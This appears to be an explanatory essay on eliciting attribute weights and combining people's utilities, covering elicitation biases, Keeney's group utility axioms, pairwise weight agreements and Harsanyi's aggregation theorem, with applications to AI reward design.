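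Later experiments suggest that people's sensitivity to attribute ranges depends on how the question is asked. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range at all, while swing and trade-off weights responded, but less than they should have. Lin's *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (2013) found the same difference between methods, and the AHP performed like direct rating. Lin tried to make the AHP more sensitive with a bottom-up procedure, in which people compare the options before they weight the attributes, but the weights remained less sensitive to range than swing and trade-off weights. In von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), people also adjusted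 their weights too little, but less so when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest a more charitable reading. People can rank attributes by importance before seeing any options, perhaps because they already have a plausible set in mind. Someone who rates fuel economy twice as important as heaviness may be thinking of the cars that exist. On this view, they have no reason to revise the rating when an experimenter invents more economical cars, and would do so only if the plausible options changed radically. An analyst could then keep the weights and set each attribute's range to match the one people have in mind.

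The idea is sensible, but in the one direct test among these studies, Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others. Even if this reading is right, it helps a designer only if the designer can find out what range each person had in mind. Otherwise the person states a weight for one range and the reward applies it to another. The same problem arises when a developer writes a rubric for a language model's answers and assigns points for importance without saying how bad or good an answer can be on each item.

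### Five methods, five sets of weights

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recruited 407 people, mostly students, for an experiment conducted on the early web. Each participant thought of three jobs relevant to their situation, picked two to five attributes such as salary, and weighted the attributes by all five methods in the table, in random order. The methods should agree, because they all estimate the same ratios. All five ranked the same job first for 69% of participants and ranked all three jobs identically for 56%.

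The weights themselves differed more. On the AHP's ordinary scale, participants on average gave their most important attribute nearly four times the weight of the second most important. The average ratio was about 1.2 to 1.6 with direct rating, swing weighting and trade-offs, and slightly higher with SMART. If there are only two attributes, a ratio of 4 means weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while a ratio of 1.5 means 0.6 and 0.4.

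Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen trace the differences to how people choose numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, as did 44% in SMART. The AHP pairs numbers with phrases. Some participants used a modified scale in which "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 2.33 instead of 5, but they chose the phrase about as often as the others did (18% of the time against 22%). If they had been thinking about ratios, they would have chosen stronger phrases. Apparently many participants used numbers and phrases mainly to rank the attributes, and the method's scale determined the distances between them.

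*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) illustrates the effect with a person weighting four attributes. Under SMART, which starts at 10 and goes up, the person might assign 10, 20, 40 and 70. Under swing weighting, which starts at 100 and goes down, the same person might assign 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is the same, but the top attribute's normalized weight is 0.50 under SMART and 0.29 under swing weighting.

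Trade-off questions have problems too, even though people answer them in units such as minutes or euros. Only 36 of 373 participants gave perfectly consistent trade-off answers, and all 36 had declared every attribute equally important. Another 35 gave at least one answer that implied an attribute was worth nothing, for example that the best salary with the worst career prospects was no better than the worst of both. The questions were hard to answer without an analyst's help, and some attributes, such as job security, had no natural unit.

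Agreement between weighting methods doesn't show which one is right, so Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, compared four methods with an outside standard, the weights given by managers at the Department of Energy. Two hundred people weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste repositories in the United States using ratios, swing weighting, trade-offs, and pricing out, in which people say how much money an improvement is worth. The ratio and swing methods were internally consistent and agreed fairly well with each other, but their weights matched the managers' poorly. Trade-offs were the least consistent. Pricing out produced different weights from the other methods, and these were the closest to the managers'.

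Agreement with the managers measures accuracy only if the participants wanted what the managers wanted, and there is no reason to expect that. The finding about consistency is more useful. People can be consistent because they know their own preferences or because they follow an easy rule, such as going down in tens, and a consistency check doesn't show which.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners may use whichever method they like, preferably more than one. This is reasonable advice for a choice between three jobs. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt similarly found that the students' faulty weights changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases, but each problem had five options, spread widely over six attributes. A system that learns from a reward can choose among a vast number of behaviours, many of them differing only slightly, so smaller errors in the weights can change which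 one it chooses.

### Splitting attributes and spreading weights evenly

An attribute tends to receive more weight if the analyst divides it into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt were among the first to report this splitting bias, in 1988. Coarse scores can produce it. Suppose a manager at the clinic gives accuracy 100 points and speed 80, so accuracy has a weight of 0.56. The analyst then splits accuracy into missed emergencies and false alarms, and the manager gives them 100 and 90 points and keeps speed at 80. The two parts of accuracy now have a combined weight of 0.70, although the manager's opinion of accuracy has not changed.

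Some methods build the bias in. SMARTER, a shortcut version of SMART, asks only for the order of the attributes and calculates the weights from it. The attribute in place i out of n gets

wᵢ = (1/n)·(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

For two attributes this gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and for three it gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. So if an analyst splits the less important of two attributes and both parts still rank below the other one, the combined weight of the two parts is 0.39, up from 0.25 before the split. Pöyhönen points out that this happens even when a person answers with perfect consistency.

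Pöyhönen also criticises the early experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In one of Pöyhönen's own comparisons, participants weighted two objectives as wholes and then weighted their parts, two for the first objective and four for the second. The second objective's average weight rose from about 0.5 to 0.64 when the objectives were split. One participant's weight for it barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.79, and for others, splitting an attribute reduced its weight. The bias is therefore real on average, but a designer who corrected everyone's weights by the same amount would make some of them worse.

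Splitting one attribute into several criteria can give it too much weight in a reward. For example, a developer who writes six items about politeness and one about truth may give politeness far more influence than intended, because politeness was easier to describe in detail.

A related error is to give every attribute nearly the same weight. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five methods on 146 students choosing a form of public transport. The AHP and the best-worst method produced weights that were less equal than those from SMART, swing weighting and dividing a fixed number of points. In the best-worst method, people compare the most important attribute with each of the others, and then each of the others with the least important.

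All five methods also gave less even weights when the attributes were in a hierarchy, where people weight a few broad objectives first, weight the attributes within each one separately, and multiply. Rezaei and colleagues regard this as a remedy, but it is hard to be sure, because the hierarchy can make the weights less even by itself. If one objective has two attributes and another has four, a person who always divides weight evenly will give each attribute 1/6 in a flat list. In the hierarchy, the same person will give 1/4 to each of the first objective's attributes and 1/8 to each of the second's, without having judged their importance any more carefully. Similarly, the AHP may look good on this test partly because its scale pushes ratios up.

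### The effect of the first number

When people are asked for a weight, they can start from a figure they have just seen and adjust it too little, an error called anchoring. SMART has a low anchor of 10, and swing weighting has a high anchor of 100. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) reports that students gave the most important attributes more weight under SMART than under swing weighting, and the least important ones less. The students' true weights were unknown, but an earlier estimation task of Rezaei's had correct answers, and in that task both methods gave too little weight to the more important attributes and too much to the less important ones. The best-worst method, which has an anchor at each end, gave larger differences between the weights than either method, which is probably an improvement given the errors in the estimation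 task.

Sun and colleagues tested anchoring in midvalue splitting by asking 320 participants from six European countries to imagine renting an apartment, with rents from €700 to €1,500 and commutes from 5 to 20 kilometres. For each attribute, the researchers proposed two low halfway points to one group, two high ones to a second, a low and a high one to two more groups in opposite orders, and none to a fifth. For rent, the low proposals were €860 and €1,020 and the high ones €1,340 and €1,180. Participants then stated their own halfway points. The table gives the averages on a scale from 0, the lowest rent or shortest commute in the range, to 1, the highest or longest.

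| Proposals | Halfway point for rent | Halfway point for commute | Value of the third apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Two high | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The gap of 0.07 for rent equals €56 over the full range. The last column shows its effect on a whole option. Earlier in the questionnaire, each participant had adjusted three apartments until they were equally good. The procedure gave the first two a value of 0.5 whatever the curves looked like, so the third should also have had a value of 0.5. Its value was significantly above 0.5 in every group, and high anchors moved it furthest away. Even in the group with no anchor, people's curves were inconsistent with their direct comparisons.

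Both remedies brought the value of the third apartment closer to 0.5 than high anchors did, and their results did not differ significantly. Leaving out the proposal seems the better choice because it is simpler than making two opposite ones. Neither remedy helps with people who do not understand the task. The researchers excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire because their answers fell outside the permitted range or were identical for all three points.

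Trade-off questions have a less obvious anchor. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, added distance to the shops as a third attribute and analysed answers from 336 people. The study used the same 440 recruits and questionnaire as the first experiment, so the two are not independent. Most participants cared most about rent and least about distance to the shops.

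An analyst usually measures every attribute against the most important one. For example, a person choosing a home imagines paying the highest rent and lowers it until the saving is as good as having the shortest commute. Someone who stops too soon undervalues the commute. The analyst can instead measure every attribute against the least important one, by asking how much shorter a long commute must become to be as good as living next to the shops. Someone who stops too soon here overvalues the commute, because a small improvement in it appears to match the whole improvement in the distance to the shops. Consistent with this, the attribute of middle importance had an average weight of 0.27 with the first kind of question and 0.33 with the second. For one participant, the two weights differed by 0.66.

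Sun and colleagues' remedy is to ask both kinds of question and calculate the weights that fit all the answers best. This gave the middle attribute an average weight of 0.30. They count this as a reduction in bias, which is right if the two errors are about equal in size. But a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them whether or not the true weight does. With three attributes, the calculation also always gives the least important attribute the same weight as the second kind of question alone, so the experiment could not test the remedy on that attribute.

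Sun and colleagues extend their warning about starting points to decision-support software. The warning would apply equally to a language model that conducts the interview, since any figure the model offers as an example can become an anchor.

### Whether there is a true weight to find

A measurement error normally implies a true value that the measurement missed, but many psychologists doubt that preferences have such a value. On a view that Sun and colleagues credit to Paul Slovic, people construct a preference when an analyst asks a question, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than looking up a stored one.

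Much of the evidence above fits this view. People who had a ready-made weight for salary would not halve it because a scale started at 100 instead of 10. But the answers are not arbitrary. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, any two methods put the same job first for at least three quarters of participants. Swing and trade-off weights respond to changes in range, though not enough. The anchors in the apartment study moved the halfway point by 0.07, which is less than answers typically varied between people in the same group. People seem to come to the interview with a fairly stable order of priorities and a rough sense of which differences are large, and then work out the exact numbers there, using the materials the analyst provides.

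The two views differ on which biases are mistakes. If people construct their weights, neither the low-anchor nor the high-anchor curve is the true one, and the experiment shows only that the analyst influenced the answers. Range insensitivity is a mistake on either view. If someone's answers imply that a point of accuracy is worth six minutes of waiting, and then 36 minutes because the list of options is longer, they have contradicted themselves unless they changed their mind about waiting, which the experimenters gave them no reason to do.

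Preference construction is probably most important for trade-offs that people have never had to make. Most adults have weighed rent against a commute, but very few have had to decide how many deaths on a transplant waiting list would justify a fairer distribution of hearts between regions. People's first answer to such an unfamiliar question may depend heavily on how the choice is described. They may still be able to form a considered view, but they will need time and information, and a single questionnaire provides little of either.

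### Checking and correcting the answers

Analysts who work with clients in person usually show them what their weights imply, point out contradictions and let them revise. Many analysts believe this removes most of the biases. Pöyhönen found no reports of the biases from real applications, but adds that practitioners do not usually check for them. In a small trial, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen reduced the biases by teaching participants how the weighting methods work, though they describe the result as very preliminary. The experiments on surveys without such help are more relevant to AI training, where developers typically collect judgments from many annotators who work alone.

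Asking more questions than the calculation needs is an easier safeguard. The extra answers expose contradictions and average out some of the random error, but they don't remove an error that affects all the answers in the same way. In the apartment study, a participant could pass the consistency check even if the anchor had shifted their whole curve. To detect such an error, the analyst has to ask in a different way, for instance by following a swing question with a trade-off question, or by asking the same question over a longer range.

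The analyst can also accept imprecise answers. In preference programming, which Ahti Salo and Hämäläinen developed, people state intervals instead of single numbers and narrow them only until one option is clearly best. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen tried it with groups choosing between traffic plans for Helsinki and found that it helped structure the discussion. They did not test whether the groups chose better plans.

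Suppose the clinic's patients say only that accuracy is between three and five times as important as speed, over the stated ranges. The weight on accuracy is then between 0.75 and 0.83. Careful's utility is in the same range, Balanced's is 0.5 and Fast's is at most 0.25, so the patients' ranking of the three is certain without further questions. But if the clinic adds a fourth policy that scores 0.8 on both speed and accuracy, its utility is 0.8 whatever the weights. That falls within Careful's range, so the clinic can't tell whether patients would prefer the new policy to Careful.

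## Group utility functions that treat people as attributes

Even when the clinic trusts its utilities for patients and managers, it has two utilities for each option and needs one. In the early 1970s, Ralph Keeney and Craig Kirkwood used the formulas for combining attributes to combine people's utilities. In the clinic's formula, the utilities of patients and managers replace those for speed and accuracy, and the result is a group utility. Kirkwood developed the method in his thesis, *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups* (1972), which Keeney supervised. It was meant for people who decide on behalf of others, such as a school board choosing a plan for a new school.

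### Arrow's conditions, with utilities instead of rankings

Keeney (1974), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, started from a famous negative result. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy five conditions that look reasonable. Keeney kept the conditions but replaced the rankings with utilities:

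- **B1.** There are at least two members and two options, and the rule gives group utilities for every possible set of individual utilities.
- **B2.** If the group prefers a to b, it still does after some members' utilities for a go up and nothing else changes.
- **B3.** Removing an option leaves the group utilities of the others equivalent, so that at most their zero and unit change.
- **B4.** For any a and b, some set of individual utilities makes the group prefer a to b.
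- **B5.** No member gets their way on every pair of options regardless of what the others want.

Any formula in which group utility rises with each member's utility satisfies all five, so the impossibility disappears. But the formula now depends on how one person's numbers compare with another's. Keeney cites the economist Amartya Sen, who had shown that a rule of this kind needs such comparisons to work for all possible preferences. In the clinic, the two utilities add up to 1.1 for Fast, 1.0 for Balanced and 0.9 for Careful. If we divide the managers' utilities by ten, which doesn't change their preferences, Careful wins instead of Fast.

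An analyst can also change the comparison by accident. The clinic's utilities run from 0 for the hopeless policy to 1 for the perfect one, and neither is available. Suppose the analyst drops both and rescales each group's utilities so that its worst remaining policy gets 0 and its best gets 1. An equal-weight sum then ties all three policies, which violates B3. To satisfy B3, the analyst must change the weights to 3 for patients and 4 for managers, because the patients' old utilities spanned 0.6 and the managers' 0.8. Keeney's simpler solution is to keep the scales and weights fixed once they are set, even if the options that defined 0 and 1 are dropped.

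B5 is a weak safeguard. It holds even when one of two members has a weight of 0.99 and so decides every choice between options whose utilities for that member differ by more than about 0.01. *A Note on a Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, by Dias and Sarabando (2012), proposes stronger versions that limit any one person's influence.

### Assumptions C1, C2 and C3

The five conditions allow a huge range of formulas, which Keeney narrows with further assumptions. Under C1, if two options differ only in one member's utility, the group follows that member's preferences. This includes preferences between gambles, so group utility must be linear in each member's utility when the others stay constant, which gives the multilinear form.

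Kirkwood points out that someone who cares about balance might reject C1, because they might prefer the last person to be badly off if everyone else is. C1 rules out this preference, which many people will see as an advantage. It also rules out extra caution on someone's behalf. If a patient would accept a gamble that affects only them, a clinic director who follows C1 can't refuse it for them.

Under C2, if two options differ only in two members' utilities, the choice between them doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is. Together with C1, this leads to the multiplicative form. Keeney presents C2 as sufficient, but C2 alone would also allow a sum of the square roots of people's utilities. Under C3, if two options differ only for two members and both are indifferent between them, the group is indifferent too. This leads to the weighted sum.

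*Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* (Keeney and Kirkwood, 1975) also derives special forms of this kind and discusses which group decisions the conditions suit. The stronger assumptions save a great deal of work, as they do with attributes. Kirkwood also counts the work an analyst saves by treating everyone alike, so that swapping two people's utilities never changes the group's utility.

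| Assumptions | Group formula | Constants for 50 people | Constants if it treats all 50 alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Multilinear | About 1.1 quadrillion | 49 |
| C1 and C2 | Multiplicative | 50 | 1 |
| C3 | Additive | 49 | 0 |

Between these extremes, Kirkwood suggests sorting people into groups and treating everyone within a group alike. A school board, for example, might treat parents of schoolchildren as one group and other residents as another.

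### From the sum to the product

For two people whom the formula treats alike, the multiplicative form is

U = p(u₁ + u₂) + (1 − 2p)u₁u₂,

where p is the group utility when one person is at 1 and the other at 0. To find p, Kirkwood has the decision maker compare that unequal outcome with a gamble that puts both people at 1 with probability p and both at 0 otherwise. The p that makes the two equally good is the constant. If it is 0.5, the product drops out and U is the plain average. Lower values favour options that are acceptable to both people, as the clinic's three policies show.

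| p | Fast | Careful | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.365 | 0.265 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Balanced overtakes Fast once p falls below about 0.29. As p approaches 0, the constant k in the multiplicative formula grows without limit, and the formula reduces to the product of the two utilities. This pure product no longer quite satisfies C1, because when the managers' utility is 0, nothing the clinic does for the patients changes the product. The position of the zero also starts to matter, as it does when a designer multiplies reward-model scores, so Nash's version of the product measures gains from a disagreement point.

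The constant matters more in larger groups. Suppose p is 1/3 for every pair and everyone has a utility of 0.5. The group utility is then 0.42 for two people but only 0.055 for ten, while an additive formula would give 0.5 for both. Kirkwood plots the formula for two and for ten people, finds that the constant makes a substantial difference with ten, and recommends checking whether changing the constant changes the decision.

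### What C3 adds

A year later, Keeney (1975), in a revision of *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, illustrated the weighted sum with two coin tosses that each yield a pair of utilities, one for each of two people. One toss yields (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the other yields (1, 1) or (0, 0). These are the crossed and matched tosses used to test additive independence, with people in place of attributes. Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 either way and is indifferent, so C3 requires the group to be indifferent too. C3 therefore treats the balance of utility between people as unimportant.

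Keeney observes that a group might prefer the matched toss as fairer, because both people always end up equal. Kirkwood is less sure which is better. The matched toss carries a 50% chance that both people do badly, whereas the crossed toss always leaves one person doing well. A government that most wants to avoid a disaster in every region at once would choose the crossed toss, and its p would be above 0.5.

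Rewarding balance in this way can lead the group to choose an option that everyone in it likes less. Let p be 0.25 and suppose that a new policy would certainly give patients and managers a utility of 0.6 each. Both prefer it to the matched toss, which is worth only 0.5 to each of them. But the formula gives the new policy 0.48 and the toss 0.5, so the group chooses the toss. The formula penalises outcomes in which both are moderately satisfied, because each side's gains count for more when the other is doing well.

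Keeney's revision also shows that the form of the group utility function depends on its inputs. In 1974 the inputs were people's utilities for definite outcomes, and the group then averaged over the possible outcomes. If the inputs are people's expected utilities instead, B1–B5 alone imply the weighted sum. Two gambles that give every person the same expected utility have identical inputs, so the group must be indifferent between them, and the economist John Harsanyi had already proved that this indifference makes the function additive. Keeney's 1976 version, also titled *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, presents the weighted sum as a consequence of the five assumptions.

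All these calculations assume that the members agree on probabilities, and Keeney sets disagreement about probabilities aside as an important but separate problem. Patients and managers may well disagree about how often the Fast policy would miss an emergency. Their expected utilities would then differ because of their forecasts as well as their preferences.

### The expected product and the product of expected utilities

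When outcomes are uncertain, a designer can multiply people's utilities within each outcome and then average the products, or average each person's utility across outcomes and then multiply the averages. An even lottery between utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 0 on the expected product, because one of the two people has zero utility in each outcome, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the product of expected utilities.

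Suppose the clinic's system chooses Fast or Careful for each patient with equal probability. Both groups then have an expected utility of 0.5, so the product of expected utilities is 0.25, the same as for Balanced. The expected product is the average of 0.18 and 0.08, or 0.13, which makes random switching much worse than Balanced. A designer who says that the system should "maximise the product" has to choose between the product of expected utilities and the expected product.

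Ranking options by the expected product of utilities can go against a unanimous preference, as the multiplicative formula did above. Ranking them by the product of expected utilities avoids this, because that product rises whenever everyone's expected utility rises from a positive level, but it violates the independence axiom. For example, the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0, so the group ranks them equally, yet it ranks a lottery between them above either one. The weighted sum avoids both problems but ignores how evenly utility is distributed.

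Ordinary training raises the average reward, so if the reward is the product of the stakeholders' utilities, training raises the expected product. Maximising the product of expected utilities is harder, because a designer would have to track each stakeholder's average utility over many outputs before multiplying.

Bossert and Peters link the choice between adding and multiplying people's utilities to how each person combines attributes. If everyone's utility is a sum over attributes, the group should maximise a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. If everyone's utility is a product over attributes, the group should maximise a Nash product of people's expected utilities, each raised to a power that serves as that person's weight.

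The main condition behind this result is choice independence, which requires that the group's choice on one attribute depend only on people's utilities for that attribute. If the group's utility is a sum over people, and each person's utility is a sum over attributes, the terms can be regrouped into a separate total for each attribute, so the group can settle the attributes one at a time. A product of products can be regrouped in the same way, but not a sum of products. The result also requires a technical regularity condition and efficiency, meaning that the group never chooses a lottery when another would make everyone better off.

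Choice independence is a strong requirement because it prevents the group from considering patients' losses on accuracy when it decides about speed, even if compensating them would be easy. The theorem also assumes that every combination of attribute levels is available, in which case the clinic would choose the policy that is best on every attribute. Finally, everyone's preferences must have the same structure, so the theorem doesn't cover a group that combines patients whose preferences are additive with a doctor for whom speed and accuracy are complements.

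The multiplicative half of the result also requires the attributes to be statistically independent, a condition Bossert and Peters (1998) do not state. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a coin toss between the best level of both attributes and the worst level of both has an expected utility of 0.5 for someone who multiplies, but the product of the two attributes' expected utilities is 0.25. The result therefore fits their example, in which people bargain over several separate goods, better than it fits a system whose speed comes at the expense of its accuracy.

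### Who sets the constants

Someone has to choose the welfare weights in the weighted sum, and Keeney distinguishes two cases. In the benevolent dictator problem, an individual outside the formula imposes the rule, and the group utility function is that individual's own. In the participatory group problem, the members must agree on the rule themselves.

To set the weights, a benevolent dictator ranks the situations in which one person has a utility of 1 and everyone else has 0. Suppose the clinic's director would rather raise the patients from 0 to 1 than raise the managers by the same amount. Keeney then asks how far the patients would have to rise for their gain to be exactly as good as the managers' full gain. If the director says 0.5, the patients' weight is twice the managers', so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Careful then scores 0.57, Balanced 0.50 and Fast 0.43, whereas Fast would have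 scored highest with equal weights.

Keeney admits that these questions are hard. The director must picture what 0 and 1 mean to each group and then judge how much each change matters. In a participatory group, every member must make the same judgments, and then the members must reach a consensus. Keeney concedes that this may be impossible, in which case they can't use the model as intended.

By these definitions, a company that develops an AI system is usually the dictator, benevolent or not. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave by default. It turned the answers into guidelines, then decided through internal reviews what to change in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models are meant to behave. The company therefore decided how much the participants' preferences counted. OpenAI's *Our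 approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a public feedback mechanism. OpenAI didn't describe calculating a group utility, so the comparison with Keeney concerns only who makes the final decision.

OpenAI also says that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and it lets users personalise its models. Personalisation makes the group problem smaller, because people who can each have their own option don't need to compromise. But someone still has to choose the defaults and the limits of personalisation for everybody.

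Kirkwood's version of the theory allows the decision maker to have their own interests. The utility function has one part for the attributes the decision maker cares about directly, another for the utilities of other people, and a third for the interaction between them. An AI developer might put cost in the first part. The developer sets the weights on both its own interests and everyone else's, and a stakeholder who sees only the second part can't tell how much that part counts in the overall utility.

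### Agreements between pairs

Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, describe how a participatory group can find its weights without anyone comparing utilities directly. Two people who disagree about a single number negotiate a compromise, and the analyst calculates the weights from it.

In their example, two people have different utilities for money.

| Amount | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
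|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose they agree on a joint utility of 0.55 for $500. This is four fifths of the way from the second person's figure to the first's, so the first person's weight is 0.8 and the second's is 0.2. Their joint utility for $200 must then be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the same weights determine their joint utility for any other amount.

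If the pair chose 0.32 for $200 instead, it could go against both members' preferences. For example, one gamble might offer a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of nothing, and another a 75% chance of $200, a 12% chance of $1,000 and a 13% chance of nothing. Both people prefer the first gamble, one by 0.30 to 0.27 and the other by 0.45 to 0.42, but the pair would prefer the second by 0.36 to 0.33.

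The method also works with attribute weights. The clinic's patients give speed a weight of 0.2 and managers give it 0.9. If they compromise on 0.41, the patients' welfare weight is (0.9 − 0.41)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.7, the managers' is 0.3, and Careful wins. The two groups never have to discuss whose gains are larger. But if the managers bargain harder and get 0.76, their welfare weight rises to 0.8 and Fast wins, although nobody's preferences or circumstances have changed. The comparison of utilities is a result of the negotiation and may reflect patience, status or bargaining skill.

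Baucells and Sarin assume that a pair can always reach an agreement, but acknowledge that this can be difficult. In one product design decision, the marketing department wanted to enter the market early and the research department wanted better features. Having the division's vice president present greatly helped them agree on the weights. So even a participatory procedure may work best when someone in the room could impose a decision. Baucells and Sarin also warn against relying on a single compromise, and recommend showing both parties everything the compromise implies so that they can change their minds.

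Larger groups don't need an agreement between every pair. Baucells and Sarin require that if two separate coalitions each prefer one option to another, the combined coalition does too. Under this and some technical conditions, n − 1 agreements are enough for n people if the agreements link everyone together. The ratios between weights multiply along the links. If the second person's weight is 1.5 times the first's and the third's is twice the second's, the third person's weight is three times the first's, even though those two have never negotiated.

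Errors also multiply along a chain. If each of ten links overstates the next person's weight by 10%, the last person's weight is about 2.6 times what it should be. Baucells and Sarin leave open whether the choice of pairs affects the weights in practice, but the evidence on elicitation gives good reason to expect that it does. For large groups, they suggest that coalitions send representatives to negotiate. If an AI developer used this method for its users, each user's weight would depend partly on how well their representative bargained.

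## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

Keeney derived the weighted sum by assuming C3, a condition designed for groups. Two decades earlier, Harsanyi had derived the same formula from ideas about rational choice that most economists already accepted. His *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) argued that if a group chooses rationally and respects its members' unanimous preferences, it must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

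### The premises

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- The group respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

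The conclusion is that for any utility functions U₁ to Uₙ that represent the members, and any W that represents the group, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that every lottery p satisfies

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions "almost trivial", and none of them involves adding utilities. The sum comes mainly from the expected utility axioms, while the unanimity premise makes the group's utility depend on its members' utilities.

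The first half of the unanimity premise, about indifference, is enough for a weighted sum, but it allows weights of any sign. The second half makes the weights positive. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) assumes only the first half, so that if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group can choose the one the sociopath likes less.

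### A proof with coin tosses

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin tosses, shown here for the clinic's two groups. Let (x, y) be an outcome that gives patients utility x and managers utility y, and let G(x, y) be its group utility, with G(0, 0) = 0 and G(1, 1) = 1.

First compare two tosses. One yields (x, y) or (0, 0), and the other yields (x, 0) or (0, y). Patients have an expected utility of x/2 in both and managers have y/2 in both, so everyone is indifferent and the group must be too. Because the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, the two averages are equal:

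½G(x, y) + ½G(0, 0) = ½G(x, 0) + ½G(0, y).

As G(0, 0) is 0, this gives G(x, y) = G(x, 0) + G(0, y).

Next take the outcome (x, 0). By the definition of utility, patients consider it exactly as good as a gamble with a chance x of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 0). Managers get 0 whatever happens, so they are indifferent as well. The group must therefore be indifferent, and G(x, 0) = x·G(1, 0). In the same way, G(0, y) = y·G(0, 1). Putting the pieces together,

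G(x, y) = x·G(1, 0) + y·G(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum in which the patients' weight is G(1, 0), the value the group places on an outcome that is best for patients and worst for managers.

The proof assumes that such an outcome exists, but none does at the clinic, where only the perfect policy gives patients a utility of 1, and it gives managers 1 too. Harsanyi's own proof also assumed, without saying so, that people's outcomes can be combined freely. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless because ethics can discuss outcomes that are merely possible. A designer who has to rank a fixed set of outcomes may find it less acceptable, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) and several earlier works prove the theorem without it.

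A more general proof starts from the fact that the group is indifferent between two lotteries if each member's expected utility is the same in both. Group utility can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages the members' expected utilities and the group's in the same proportions, and a function that preserves averages is a weighted sum plus a constant. At the clinic, a coin toss between Fast and Careful gives both groups an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a toss between the perfect and the hopeless policy. The whole group's utilities for Fast and Careful must therefore add up to 1, as the director's 0.43 and 0.57 did.

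*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) extends the theorem to groups that violate unanimity only slightly, showing that their utility functions are still close to a weighted sum. This is reassuring for anyone training an AI system, since training rarely satisfies a condition exactly.

### The weights are still missing

The theorem guarantees that weights exist, but someone still has to choose them. At the clinic, the choice between policies depends only on the ratio of the patients' weight to the managers', so the managers' weight is fixed at 1 in the table.

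| Patients' weight | Fast | Careful | Balanced | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Fast |
| 4/3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | Three-way tie |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.50 | Careful |

Moving from Fast to Careful raises the patients' utility by 0.6 and lowers the managers' by 0.8, so Careful wins if the patients' weight is more than 4/3 of the managers' and Fast wins if it is less. Balanced is never the only winner, because its score is again the average of the other two. A tiny change in the ratio of the weights around 4/3 moves the clinic from one extreme to the other.

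A weighted sum can still select a compromise. If Balanced gave each group 0.55, it would win whenever the patients' weight was between 1 and 1.8 times the managers'. If it gave each group 0.45, it would lose at every ratio. The unanimity premise supports that result, since both groups would prefer a coin toss between Fast and Careful to Balanced.

The 4/3 also depends on how the clinic scaled the utilities. Dividing the managers' utilities by ten would lower it to 2/15. A statement such as "both groups have equal weight" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the two scales. Even with fixed scales, the weights may not be unique. If patients and managers had identical utility functions, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same results as 0.5 and 0.5.

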